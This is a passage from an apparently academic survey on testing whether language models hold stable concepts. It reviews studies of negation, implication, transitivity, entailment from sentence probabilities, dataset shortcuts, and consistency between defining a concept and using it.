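These numbers would be coherent as degrees of belief. Someone who is 80% sure that a golden retriever is a dog should be 20% sure that it is not, and certain that exactly one of the two claims is true, so her score on the rule would be 1. ModelLog gives only 0.68 because it treats the two events as independent. It therefore assigns a weight of 0.16 to both continuations being acceptable and another 0.16 to neither. Only probabilities of 1 and 0 would earn a perfect score, so rho increases with confidence as well as agreement.

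The two standards also give different results for "dog implies mammal". Probabilities of 0.3 for "dog" and 0.2 for "mammal" would be incoherent as beliefs, since every dog is a mammal. Yet satisfaction is 1 − 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.76, just above the baseline.

Richardson and colleagues deliberately treat the events as independent. Each event comes from a separate query to the model, and they want the rule to supply the connection between them. This is reasonable for acceptable continuations, because two continuations can both be acceptable or both be odd even when one sentence negates the other. But it limits what we can conclude from a bad score. People seldom call a golden retriever "a mammal" when they could call it "a dog". A model might give "mammal" a low probability for this reason alone, even if it would accept the inference from "dog" to "mammal" when asked.

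A model can also pass by rejecting the premise. If "dog" and "mammal" both have a probability of 0.1, satisfaction of the implication is 0.91 and rho is 0.64, even though the model rejects two true sentences. As a check, Richardson and colleagues ran a version that requires every true statement in an item to hold, which makes the baseline for two statements 0.25. The model with 0.1 and 0.1 drops to a rho of −0.32, while the one with 0.9 and 0.6, which failed the implication, rises to 0.39. This version no longer tests consistency alone, because scoring it requires knowing which statements are true.

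Richardson and colleagues test mutual exclusivity by requiring exactly one of "mammal" and "reptile" to be acceptable, which is stronger than incompatibility. A model with a probability of 0.1 for each word would almost never accept both, as incompatibility requires, but its probability of satisfying the "exactly one" rule would be only 0.18.

The results can also depend on the calibration. For "airplane" after "A computer is not an", Richardson and colleagues report a calibrated probability of 0.58, but their formula gives about 0.23. Both are far above the near-zero figure for "A computer is an", but the model passes the negation rule with 0.58 and fails it with 0.23. When they tried two other ways of setting C, their general findings held, though scores on items about places changed considerably.

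### Entailment from the probabilities of sentences

A tester might also look for entailments in ordinary text, without writing a question for each one. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, proved that this is possible in principle. They start from a view close to inferential role semantics, counting a model as encoding sentence meanings if one can recover from it which sentences entail which.

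The proof depends on assumptions about how people choose what to say. In the simplest version, speakers pick at random from all the sentences they believe. Suppose a speaker has just said "Rex is a golden retriever". If that entails "Rex is a dog", she believes both, so she is as likely to say the second sentence as to repeat the first. "Rex likes children" is less likely on average, because some speakers who believe Rex is a golden retriever do not believe he likes children. So x entails y exactly when p(xy) = p(xx), where p(xy) is the probability of a text that begins with x followed by y.

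Real speakers do not choose at random, so Merrill and colleagues also describe "Gricean" speakers, after the philosopher Paul Grice. These speakers try to convey as much information as they can at the least cost, and saying something that already follows from what they have said gains them nothing. For them, x entails y exactly when

p(xy) / p(x$) = p(yy) / p(y$)

The symbol $ marks the end of the text. The right side compares the probability of repeating y with the probability of stopping after y. Repeating y adds no information, so this ratio shows how often speakers say y when it is uninformative. The left side makes the same comparison after x. If the two ratios are equal, y adds no information after x either, so x must already convey it. The entailment score is the logarithm of the left side minus the logarithm of the right side, and it should be zero when x entails y.

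Finding these probabilities by counting sentences in a corpus is impractical. Merrill and colleagues estimate that testing four-word sentences would take a corpus of about 10¹⁰ sentences, roughly the size of GPT-3's training data, and that testing ten-word sentences would take about 10¹⁷. A language model can estimate the probability of a sentence it has never seen, but the test requires the probability of saying y twice in a row. People rarely do this, so training does little to make a model's estimate of it accurate. The test did work better than chance on an invented language with seven utterances and simulated Gricean speakers.

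Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, then tried the test on real models, from GPT-2 to Llama 2, with standard collections of sentence pairs. The score separated entailed pairs from the others better than chance, but entailed pairs scored higher, whereas the theory predicted they would score lower.

They attribute this to people being more redundant than Gricean speakers. They searched books, news, reviews and other texts for sentences that followed from the five sentences before them. Depending on the source, between 0.24% and 1.88% of sentences did, while the theory predicts roughly one in 100,000. Of these, about 44% were repetitions, often for emphasis, and about 36% were summaries or conclusions, such as "So Rex is a golden retriever" after a description of a dog's coat, ears and pedigree.

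Repetition to guard against misunderstanding does not seem to explain the reversal, because the results were still reversed in a version of the test designed to cancel out such repetition. Merrill and colleagues think the reversal is more likely to come from people stating conclusions, since an explanation makes the sentence after it easier to process and so more worth saying. They also allow that the models may have estimated the probabilities badly.

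The result is good evidence that next-word prediction picks up something about entailment. The test is less useful as a probe, because a tester without labelled examples would have read the scores backwards. Reversing the test does not fully solve this, since pairs that depended on "and" and "or", and most that depended on numbers, followed the original direction. Merrill and colleagues built tests for quantifiers and some grammatical constructions, but none for category words, so the right direction for "dog" and "mammal" is uncertain. According to a correction to the 2022 proof, some rare pairs that nearly contradict each other can also score zero, as if one entailed the other.

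### Shortcuts

A model can give the right label without drawing the inference. This is especially likely when developers train a model on the same kind of sentence pairs they use to test it, because people who write thousands of pairs fall into habits that the model can use to predict the label.

Some writing habits make it possible to guess the label from the hypothesis alone. Proebsting and Poliak trained a classifier to label SNLI pairs without seeing the premise, and it was right 72% of the time, compared with about 33% for guessing among the three labels. They then had three language models write new pairs using the instructions given to SNLI's human writers. On these pairs, classifiers that saw only the hypothesis were right 86% to 96% of the time. In the pairs GPT-4 wrote, 90% of the hypotheses containing the word "cat" were contradictions, and the phrase "swimming in a pool" appeared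 more than 10,000 times. A system trained on such data could label "A cat is asleep" a contradiction of "A dog is running" without knowing anything about how "cat" and "dog" are related.

De Paiva and colleagues found recent models less prone to this kind of guessing on their mathematical pairs. That makes sense, since a general-purpose model usually hasn't learned its answers from the patterns in a single dataset. Testers can check for guessing by rerunning the probe without the premises.

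Word overlap is another shortcut, because in many datasets a premise usually entails a hypothesis that reuses its words. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, counted 2,158 examples in one training set that supported this pattern and only 261 that went against it. They built a test from pairs where the pattern fails, such as "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor". Four systems that had done well on the ordinary test called nearly all of these pairs entailments, so their accuracy was mostly below 10%, when guessing would give 50%. A similar item for "dog" would pair the premise "The dog chased the reptile" with the hypothesis "The reptile chased the dog".

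General-purpose models also use a shortcut, which comes from pre-training. *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (2023) reports that models were more likely to predict "entails" when they already classified the hypothesis as true. The test replaced each premise with a random one, so that the hypothesis no longer followed. The models still predicted "entails" too often, especially for familiar hypotheses. *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024) compares the effect to guessing from the hypothesis alone, but traces it to facts learned in pre-training rather than flaws in a dataset.

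Probes of ordinary concepts can be hard to interpret when they test familiar facts, such as "A golden retriever is a mammal". A model could have stored that fact separately, with no connection to "dog". Accepting the sentence would then be weak evidence that the inference from "dog" to "mammal" is part of the inferential role "dog" has in the model.

Dataset builders now try to block shortcuts in advance. Chomphooyod, Ngui and colleagues (2026) built a set of questions about Southeast Asian cultures for *SEA-NLI*. They kept the hypotheses for each premise close in length, banned contradictions that merely add "not", and removed pairs that a simple word-counting classifier could label correctly. They also banned entailments that merely swap a general word and a specific one, such as "animal" and "dog", because these are too easy.

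A probe of "dog" cannot use that last rule, because it has to test the step from "dog" to "animal". It can instead keep the hypothesis and change the premise. A model that has the inference should classify "Rex is a mammal" as following from "Rex is a dog", but not from "Rex is a pet".

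## What the probes have found

Small base models break the negation rule on most items, and larger base models break the implication rules more often than smaller ones from the same family. Stronger models do far better on some tests of negation but still fail others. People break some of these rules too, which affects how much a tester should infer from a model's mistakes.

### Negation and exclusion in base models

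Kassner and Schütze (2020) tested early language models on negated sentences, and Elazar and colleagues (2021) measured how consistent such models were. In September 2026, Richardson and colleagues drew on both studies to test twelve base models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, ranging from 270 million to 14 billion parameters.

The table covers the smallest and largest model in each family. Each figure is the percentage of items on which the model satisfied the rule better than the chance baseline. The "Places" column shows results for mutual exclusivity between locations, as with "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany".

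| Model | Negation | Transitivity | Forward implication | Mutual exclusivity | Places |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million | 18.5 | 81.0 | 79.7 | 48.7 | 18.5 |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 19.2 | 40.4 | 45.2 | 54.7 | 23.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 23.1 | 52.7 | 68.7 | 64.0 | 31.5 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 22.7 | 35.2 | 50.0 | 60.0 | 16.1 |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 17.2 | 76.4 | 82.8 | 58.2 | 9.1 |
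| Qwen3, 14 billion | 20.9 | 56.4 | 64.1 | 65.9 | 12.6 |

On negation, all twelve models scored between 15.9% and 23.1%. The golden retriever item, for example, beats the baseline only if "dog" has a calibrated probability above one half after either "A golden retriever is a" or "A golden retriever is not a", and below one half after the other. So on roughly four items in five, adding "not" did not move the word's probability across one half. This result hardly depends on the calibration, since no model scored above 21% with either of the other two methods Richardson and colleagues tried. The low scores on places are less certain, because the largest Gemma model scored 23.8% with the standard calibration but 59.4% with one of the others.

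The negation scores are good evidence that "not" has too little effect on the words these models predict, but weaker evidence that a model would accept both "A golden retriever is a dog" and "A golden retriever is not a dog". The test stops at the word "dog", but a true sentence could continue from there, as in "A golden retriever is not a dog to leave alone all day". People also tend to deny things somebody might have believed, so the words they write after "is not a" are often closely related to the subject.

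### Why larger models fail more implication items

In the Gemma 3 family, the transitivity score fell from 81.0% to 69.0%, 46.9% and 40.4% as the models grew. Scores in the other two families also fell with size, apart from a small rise between the two largest Qwen3 models. Forward implication scores followed much the same pattern. Richardson and colleagues warn that this does not mean larger models reason worse overall. Larger models may just spread probability differently over related words.

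One of their items shows how a better-informed model can get a worse score. A satsuma is a type of mandarin, and a mandarin is a fruit. After "Satsuma is a type of", two Gemma models gave these calibrated probabilities:

| Model | "Mandarin" | "Fruit" | Rho for "mandarin" implies "fruit" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million | 0.03 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 0.62 | 0.12 | −1.17 |

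The smaller model passes because it gives "mandarin" so little probability that it effectively rejects the premise. The larger model fails because it has learned to predict "mandarin" there, which makes "fruit" a less likely next word.

This suggests that the whole pattern may arise because the probabilities reflect people's habit of saying "dog" instead of "mammal" more than they reflect which inferences are valid. Tversky and Hemenway's *Objects, Parts, and Categories* describes the finding that one level of a classification is more basic than the others in thought and language. People asked to list attributes give very few for "furniture", many for "table" and only a few more for "card table". "Dog" seems to be at the same basic level as "table". A model that gets better at predicting text should also get better at predicting the habit of saying "dog", and so give "mammal" less probability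 after "A golden retriever is a".

Richardson and colleagues' figures fit this explanation. In all three model families, the broader word became less probable as models grew. In Gemma 3, its average probability on forward implication items fell from 0.70 to 0.45. The transitivity items are better evidence, because they also test the general link between the two categories. Between the smallest and largest Gemma models, the average probability of the final word rose from 0.64 to 0.72 in sentences like "Every dog is a mammal", but fell from 0.64 to 0.40 in sentences like "A golden retriever is a mammal". If the larger model had lost the inference from "dog" to "mammal", it should have done worse on both.

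The explanation also accounts for a difference between the model families. When Richardson and colleagues required every true statement in an item to hold, the decline on forward implication disappeared in Gemma 3, where the smallest model scored 39.5% and the largest 40.7%. It remained in Llama 3, where the score fell from 60.8% to 43.9%. In Gemma 3, the narrower word became more probable and the broader one less probable, and the two changes roughly cancelled out. In Llama 3, the probability of the narrower word stayed about the same and only that of the broader word fell.

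The satsuma item shows that the habit cannot just be a preference for everyday words, since "fruit" is much more common than "mandarin". Larger models seem to give higher probability to the more informative word, much as a person might answer "What type of thing is a satsuma?" with the nearest category. A tester could check this by supplying the narrower word first, as in "Satsuma is a type of mandarin, so it is also a type of". If "fruit" then became probable, the larger model would have the inference. Without such a test, the falling scores give little reason to think that larger models have lost the inference.

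### Answering questions that contain "not"

Post-trained models can answer questions, so testers can study negation in them without relying on next-word probabilities. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, gave eight models pairs of questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?" Almost any city except Madrid is a good answer to the second. A model that answers "Madrid" to both has in effect accepted a claim and its negation.

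Yoon and colleagues took their questions from six benchmarks, two on facts, two on invented worlds and two on pictures. They negated each question in up to four ways, with "not", "n't", "never" and "by no means", and kept 105,048 pairs after checking them. They then counted how often a model repeated its answer, looking only at questions it had first answered correctly. The average rates were:

| Model | Original answer repeated |
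|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 71.1% |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 60.9% |
| OLMo 3, 7 billion | 54.0% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 52.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.0% |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion | 47.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.7% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 37.4% |

The larger Gemma models did better here than the smaller ones. When models changed their answer, they nearly always gave something of the right kind, such as another city. Models were more likely to repeat an answer they had been confident about, which is surprising because someone who is sure that Madrid is the capital of Spain should find it easy to rule Madrid out.

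To find the cause, Yoon and colleagues looked inside several of the models, mainly the 12-billion-parameter Gemma. They found that "not" weakens the parts of the model that retrieve the original answer, such as "Madrid", and strengthens the parts that promote a favourite alternative, such as "Paris". The model does not seem to use the original answer to work out what to exclude. If the support for "Madrid" is strong enough, the model still gives that answer. The method is also likely to fail when the favourite alternative is the original answer, as in "What is not the capital of France?"

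This matters for inferential role because a claim is incompatible with its negation whatever the claim is about. In these models, how well negation works depends on the answer and how strongly the model supports it. But "not" still had an effect when the models failed, although a weaker one. When Yoon and colleagues trained the Gemma model to amplify this effect, the share of answers that changed rose from 58.1% to 96.6% on the benchmark used for training and from 46.9% to 85.0% on the other five. Performance on general tests barely changed.

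The questions are odd, however. A person might take "What is not the capital of Spain?" for a typing error and answer "Madrid". Yoon and colleagues filtered out ungrammatical and ambiguous questions but deliberately kept unnatural ones. "Never" caused particular trouble, because "What is never the capital of India?" seems to be about time. Their results are therefore better evidence about how models respond to unusual questions than about whether models understand "not".

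### Stronger models and reasoning

Other tests ask yes-or-no questions, so the model doesn't have to come up with an alternative. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* used 350 groups of questions, each with an original and four reworded versions. One group starts from "Is it true that cats are mammals?" When a rewording simply reversed the answer, models answered both versions correctly in 92% to 99% of groups.

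Stacked negations were much harder. GPT-5.4 got every version right in only half of the groups built around questions like "Is it NOT the case that it is NOT true that cats are mammals?" When it reasoned at length before answering, that share rose to 94%. Many people would also need to count the negations, so a mistake here is poor evidence about a model's concept of a cat or a mammal.

In groups about "all" and "some", however, extended reasoning lowered GPT-5.4's score for getting every version right from 92% to 20%. The model answered "Cannot be determined" to 5 of 250 questions without extended reasoning and to 119 with it, always wrongly according to the answer key. It seems to have become too cautious, since it seldom gave the opposite answer. A tester who treated "Cannot be determined" as a denial would wrongly conclude that the model had rejected these inferences, when it had only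 declined to commit itself.

The best results come from a test in which the prompt states exactly what "not" means. Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues (2026), in *Not What You Meant*, gave models sets of rules such as "e is true if f is not true" and "f is true if e is not true". These two rules allow two solutions, one where only e is true and one where only f is. Whether e counts as true depends on how one reads the rules:

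- On a "credulous" reading, e is true because it is true in at least one solution.
- On a "skeptical" reading, e is not true because it is not true in every solution.
- On a "well-founded" reading, e is undefined because the rules never settle it.

A fourth reading treats a claim as false when a search fails to prove it, and here the search would loop forever. Bao and colleagues wrote 120 sets of rules and asked about each under all four readings. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol answered every question correctly. Three open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters scored between 31% and 74%, depending on the model and the reading, and often changed their answers when the same rules appeared in a different order.

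Claude Sonnet 5 applied four definitions of "not" without a mistake, yet repeated its original answer to about 40% of Yoon and colleagues' negated questions. The two studies may have let it reason for different lengths of time, and the rules make the task much clearer. Even so, its mistakes on the questions cannot come from a general inability to handle negation. The rules mostly involve abstract propositions, so they test how the model uses "not" without testing whether it treats "dog" as excluding "reptile".

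Small base models are poor stand-ins for models like these. The 2025 paper *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* tested 14 models on 160 syllogisms, which are arguments such as "All golden retrievers are dogs, all dogs are mammals, so all golden retrievers are mammals". Six models correctly judged whether the argument was valid in more than 95% of cases. Llama 3.2 1B Instruct was correct in 51.9%, which is about chance. Its base version is one of the twelve models that Richardson and colleagues tested.

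Training matters as well as size. According to *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), Truong and colleagues found in 2023 that larger models were no better at detecting negation, and sometimes worse, until developers trained them to follow instructions. Richardson and colleagues' percentages should therefore not serve as estimates for strong post-trained models. Those models may still make the same kind of mistake, since even Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes gives a familiar answer that ignores a "not".

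### One-way contradictions

De Paiva and colleagues tested whether five models treat contradiction as symmetric by presenting their mathematical contradictions in both orders. About 10% of the judgements (49) were not symmetric. They give the total as both 495 and five times 93, which is 465. The second figure is probably right, since their collection contains 93 contradictions. They ran each test only once, so some of the asymmetries may be chance variation, and the models date from 2023 and 2024.

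Newer models make a related mistake. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) tested whether models could recognise complements, which are two claims where one is the negation of the other. "Rex is a dog" and "Rex is not a dog" are complements in either order, but only the second is the negation of the other, because negating the second would require another "not". Every model, including Grok-4, sometimes confused the two relations and so treated complements as if their order mattered, though some did so far more often than others.

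Human judgements can be asymmetric too. Kalouli, Real and de Paiva (2017), in *Correcting Contradictions*, examined 9,840 pairs of sentences based on picture captions, which paid workers had labelled in both directions. In 611 pairs, about 6%, the workers labelled one sentence as contradicting the other but not the reverse. In 8 of these, they labelled the other direction as entailment.

The figures do not support De Paiva and colleagues' remark that their models did better than these people. The 6% is a share of all pairs, including many that nobody called contradictions, while the 10% is a share of contradictions only. Each worker also saw a pair in only one order, so two people could disagree without either being inconsistent. Kalouli and colleagues mostly blame the sentences, which have the same flaw as the SNLI captions about the two women. "A fearful little boy is on a climbing wall"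 and "A fearful little boy is on the ground" may be about different boys, and the workers had no instructions on this. The study is therefore more useful as a warning about unclear items than as a measure of how illogical people are.

### Intransitive categories in people

Individual people do break transitivity. In *A demonstration of intransitivity in natural categories*, Hampton (1982) asked 20 students whether objects were lamps, chairs, beds and so on, and whether those objects and categories were furniture. A student might agree that a car headlamp is a lamp and that a lamp is furniture, but deny that a car headlamp is furniture. This pattern appeared in 22% of the cases where a student had accepted the general category as furniture. In a second experiment, with 22 students and categories such as tools, birds and vehicles, the figure was 21.2%.

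Hampton chose the objects to produce intransitive answers and expected them in about a quarter of cases, so these results don't estimate how often people reason intransitively in everyday life. They do show that the effect is systematic, because the students mostly gave intransitive answers about the same objects, and considering the exceptions did not make them withdraw the general statements. Some answers could be due to words with two senses, but Hampton calculated that this could explain at most about half of the items he checked.

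Hampton thought the students were not being illogical but took "A lamp is furniture" to mean that lamps typically are, which allows for exceptions such as headlamps. A model that accepts "A lamp is furniture" and rejects the conclusion about headlamps could be interpreting the sentence the same way. This explanation is less plausible for Richardson and colleagues' transitivity items, whose wording ("Every dog is a mammal") leaves no room for exceptions.

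People are also much steadier about clear cases than borderline ones. In *Natural categories* (1978), thirty students judged 540 pairs of an object and a category in two separate sessions. They agreed with one another and with their own earlier answers on clear cases, such as whether chairs or cucumbers are furniture. They disagreed and changed their answers on borderline cases, such as whether bookends are. Whether a golden retriever is a dog is surely closer to a clear case than a borderline one, so a model that wavered on it would be doing worse than people do on clear cases.

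### From a failed item to a missing concept

A failed item shows that a model broke a rule given a particular wording, task and amount of reasoning. The model may still be able to make the inference the item was meant to test. A low probability for "mammal" may reflect how people talk, and a wrong answer to a triple negation may come from miscounting the negations. Hampton's students clearly had the concept of furniture, even though their answers broke transitivity.

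Comparing different words helps to locate a fault. If a model breaks the negation rule for "dog", "chair" and "Madrid" alike, it probably mishandles "not", whereas a failure only with "dog" is evidence about its concept of a dog. Most published scores are averages over hundreds of items, so they are better evidence of how models handle negation and implication in general than of how they handle any particular concept.

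A role theorist cannot dismiss every failure as a slip, though, because on Block's account a concept's role consists of what it tends to do in reasoning. If a model regularly denied that golden retrievers are mammals, both when asked directly and when a text had just called them dogs, the inference from "dog" to "mammal" would be missing from the role of "dog" in that model. Whether the model would then lack the concept dog depends on which inferences the concept requires.

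## Whether a concept keeps its role across wordings and tasks

One probe shows the role that "dog" has in one setting. To find out whether the role is stable, a tester has to change something about the setting and ask again. There are at least six things she can change:

- **Repeated sampling.** She asks the same question several times, so that only the random draw of tokens differs.
- **Wording.** "Is a golden retriever a mammal?" becomes "Do golden retrievers belong to the mammals?"
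- **Task.** The model completes a sentence instead of answering a question, or sorts examples instead of giving a definition.
- **Conversation.** The same question follows different earlier text, such as a long discussion of lizards.
- **Retraining.** She compares two training runs of one design, or a base model with its post-trained version.
- **Model.** She compares models from different developers.

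A role could survive some of these changes and not others.

Stability is separate from consistency and correctness. Whales make a good example here, because calling them fish is a mistake people really make:

| A model's answers | Stable? | Consistent? | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| In every setting, whales are mammals and not fish | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| In every setting, whales are fish and not mammals | Yes | Yes | No |
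| In every setting, whales are fish, whales are mammals, and no fish is a mammal | Yes | No | Partly |
| In quizzes, whales are mammals and not fish; in stories, they are fish and not mammals | No | Within each setting | Only in quizzes |

A model that answered every question correctly would also be stable and consistent, since true answers cannot conflict. If a model makes some mistakes, its accuracy scores can hide instability. For example, if a model answers the same yes-or-no items in two tasks and gets 80% right in each, it may make the same mistakes in both, or it may make entirely different ones, in which case its answers differ on 40% of the items.

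### Asking again and rewording the question

*Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) compares the effect of rewording a question with the effect of chance. Four models answered 402 questions about facts, common misconceptions and school mathematics, each in seven equivalent wordings with five samples per wording. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and question set, two wordings differed in correctness more often than two samples of one wording. For Qwen3 8B on the misconceptions, correctness differed 17.2% of the time between wordings and 6.6% of the time between samples of one wording. In the exception, the model got only about 1% of the questions right, so correctness could rarely differ.

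Rewording therefore has an effect of its own. The comparison counts only changes between right and wrong, so a switch from one wrong answer to another would count as no change. The questions also ask for facts and calculations, so the result may not apply to an inference as familiar as the one from "dog" to "mammal".

A model can answer consistently and still be wrong. In *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, Wu and Xiao (2026) asked models about passages that use a familiar word in a special sense without defining it. In one contract, for example, "Trademarks" covers only the names on an attached list. DeepSeek V4 Flash got 229 of 761 questions about made-up business vocabularies wrong. When Wu and Xiao sampled ten more answers to each of those 229 questions, the model repeated its original wrong answer all ten times on 93 of them.

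The error rate was 44% for common words given a new meaning, 25% for invented words, and 15% for words in their usual sense. A role theorist might say that many of the errors on redefined words occur because the word's role is too stable, as when the model keeps reasoning with the ordinary role of "Trademarks" after the contract has replaced it.

### Changing a word's role on purpose

Models can also use a new meaning of a word when the prompt states it. On 1,244 questions that redefined a word, GPT-6 Astra used the new meaning 99.8% of the time, GPT-5.6 Terra 95.0% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 63.0%. Without the redefinition, the two GPT models used the usual meaning on about 98% of the questions.

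Suppose a user writes, "In this chat, 'dog' means any pet." The model should then stop inferring "Rex is a mammal" from "Rex is a dog", because Rex might be a lizard. This would change the role of the word "dog", but the concept could stay the same, and the model could still reason about dogs under another name, such as "canine". Testers should look for changes that nobody asked for, such as a model becoming more likely to call dogs reptiles after a long conversation about lizards.

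Wu and Xiao also ran a test that helps distinguish an inference the model lacks from one it has but fails to use. They had DeepSeek V4 Flash explain each term in its own words and then answer with that explanation in view. If the model had learned the special meaning, this should have helped. Accuracy rose only from 69.9% to 70.8%, because the explanations corrected 86 answers but made 79 others wrong. Providing the real definition raised accuracy to 96.6%, so the model had lacked the special meaning.

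The same method could work for "dog". If a model misclassifies Rex in some task but classifies him correctly after writing down what a dog is, it probably had the inference already. In that case, the task changed the model's access to the concept's role without changing the role itself.

### Completing a sentence and answering a question

In *RankAlign*, Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues (2025) used two tasks to test an inference close to the one from "dog" to "mammal". They measured how probable "mammal" was after "A poodle is a kind of", and how strongly a model favoured "yes" when asked whether a poodle is a mammal. The small model Gemma 2 2B favoured "yes", but the poodle example ranked only 554th among all their examples by the probability of its completion. The mismatch was reversed for olives. "Fruit" was the most probable completion of "Olives are a kind of", yet the model answered "no"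 when asked whether olives are fruit.

The two scores had a correlation of 0.76 across all the word pairs, half of which were true and half false. Much of this correlation arises because both tasks separate true pairs from false ones. The correlation was 0.55 among the true pairs and 0.45 among the false pairs. The model is fairly consistent across the two tasks in which inferences it treats as good, but much less consistent in how strongly it supports each one.

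The poodle result is weak evidence of a change in role, since completions reflect how people talk, as with the satsumas. The olive result is more troubling because the model's output in one task contradicts its output in the other. But cooks and botanists use "fruit" differently, and the two prompts may have favoured different senses.

Rodriguez and colleagues then trained the model until its yes-or-no answers ranked the pairs in nearly the same order as its completions did, raising the overall correlation to 0.94. But the yes-or-no answers became slightly worse at separating true pairs from false ones, falling from 97.0 to 93.5 on a scale where guessing scores 50. Agreement between tasks has little value if it comes from copying one task's quirks into the other.

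### Defining a concept and using it

Testers often give models exams written for people. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue that this is risky. An exam can test only a few cases. That is enough for people because they misunderstand concepts in a small number of predictable ways, so a few good questions can rule out all the likely misunderstandings. For example, someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables, instead of five, seven and five, will make the same mistake when defining haikus and when writing them.

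Mancoridis and colleagues define an interpretation of a concept as a function that marks each relevant piece of text as a valid or invalid use of the concept. Let f* be the correct interpretation and F the set of interpretations that people might have. A "keystone" is a smallest set of texts such that any member of F that agrees with f* on those texts agrees with it everywhere. A language model's interpretation may lie outside F, so it could match f* on the whole keystone and still misclassify other texts. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding.

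The argument applies to probes of "dog" too. A person who accepts that golden retrievers are dogs, that dogs are mammals and that no dog is a reptile almost certainly has the rest of the concept. A tester who draws the same conclusion about a model assumes that models go wrong in the ways people do.

To see how often models fail like this, Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme, strict dominance and the sunk cost fallacy. The models' definitions of these concepts were correct 94.2% of the time. For each concept a model defined correctly, it then had to classify examples, generate new ones under set constraints, and edit examples to make them fit the concept or stop fitting it. The reported error rates were 0.55 for classifying and 0.40 for both generating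 and editing.

These three error rates are on different scales. A model that guesses will classify half the examples correctly, so Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the classification error rate to make chance equal 1. A classification rate of 0.55 means that about 28% of the answers were wrong. The researchers did not double the other two rates, so the models did better at classifying than at generating or editing. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objects that the scaling makes the results hard to read. But the reply halves all three rates, which understates the generating and editing errors by half.

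Some of the failures have little to do with inferential role. In one case GPT-4o explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that did not rhyme, and then correctly judged that they did not. Its definition and its judgement agreed, but it lacked the skill of writing rhymes, which a person can also lack while knowing exactly what a rhyme scheme is.

Classification errors are better evidence of a gap in the role, particularly on Sellars's account, where applying a word to a case is part of the word's function. But some of the cases were hard. The examples of psychological biases came from 40 posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and behavioural scientists labelled them. Whether such a post shows a particular bias may be as borderline as whether bookends are furniture.

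Mancoridis and colleagues did not test people on the same tasks. They give examples of mistakes that they think nobody who understood the concept would make. The LessWrong reply points out that students memorise definitions they cannot apply, so a correct definition is not a perfect keystone for people either. That weakens the contrast with people, but it does not make the definition a good test of models. When the keystone also required classifying some examples correctly, models that passed it did only modestly better on ten further examples.

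Models can also fail to define a word and still use it. In *KoAGE* (2026), which tested models on Korean neologisms, commercial models answered 85.9% of multiple-choice items correctly for words they could not define, compared with 96.0% for words they could. *The Future of Facts* (2026) offers a reason for such gaps. To recognise an answer, a model has to choose among a few tokens, but to produce one it has to build a whole sequence from its full vocabulary. So when a model fails to define a word, it may still have the word's inferential role but have poor access to it.

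### Models judging their own examples

A model that misuses a concept might have a coherent concept that differs from the textbook's, or no coherent concept at all. To distinguish these cases without an answer key, Mancoridis and colleagues asked each model for an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked it in a separate query whether the text it had written was an example.

They again doubled the disagreement rate, so that 1 means chance, and report scores from 0.02 to 0.64. GPT-4o had the highest score, which means it disagreed with itself about a third of the time. OpenAI's o3-mini did so in only one or two cases in a hundred. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.04, although it had misclassified about 24% of the examples that other people wrote. It may have had stable concepts that differed from the experts'. Its low score could also mean that it picked easy examples, since it was tested on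 its own. If a model offers a golden retriever as an example of a dog and later agrees that it is one, the tester still doesn't know whether it would classify a coyote as a dog.

*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) extended the method to 491 concepts and ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Some of its tests come close to testing inferences, because the model has to name something's attributes and later judge whether that thing has them. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement averaged 0.89 for single examples, 0.78 for lists of true attributes and 0.60 for lists of examples. In one failure, Gemini 2.5 described the six-yard line on a football pitch as clearly marked, frequently observed and strategically important, then denied that the line had all the listed attributes. Long lists are easy to reject because one doubtful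 item is enough reason to do so.

Part of the disagreement is noise, meaning random variation between runs. When Mancoridis and Hitzig repeated 200 of the tests five times each, an average of 92.3% of the runs gave the most common result. On a yes-or-no test, an agreement score of 0.89 means the model contradicted itself in five or six cases in a hundred, which is no more than that noise, while a score of 0.60 means 20 in a hundred, which is well above it. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they have not fully separated real consistency from a tendency to answer "yes", which would also raise agreement on valid examples.

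They also found that models with more consistent answers reproduced more of the medical mistakes that clinicians had identified. This association held across models but not across concepts within one model. With so few models, it could have many causes, but it doesn't support the idea that more consistent models are more accurate.

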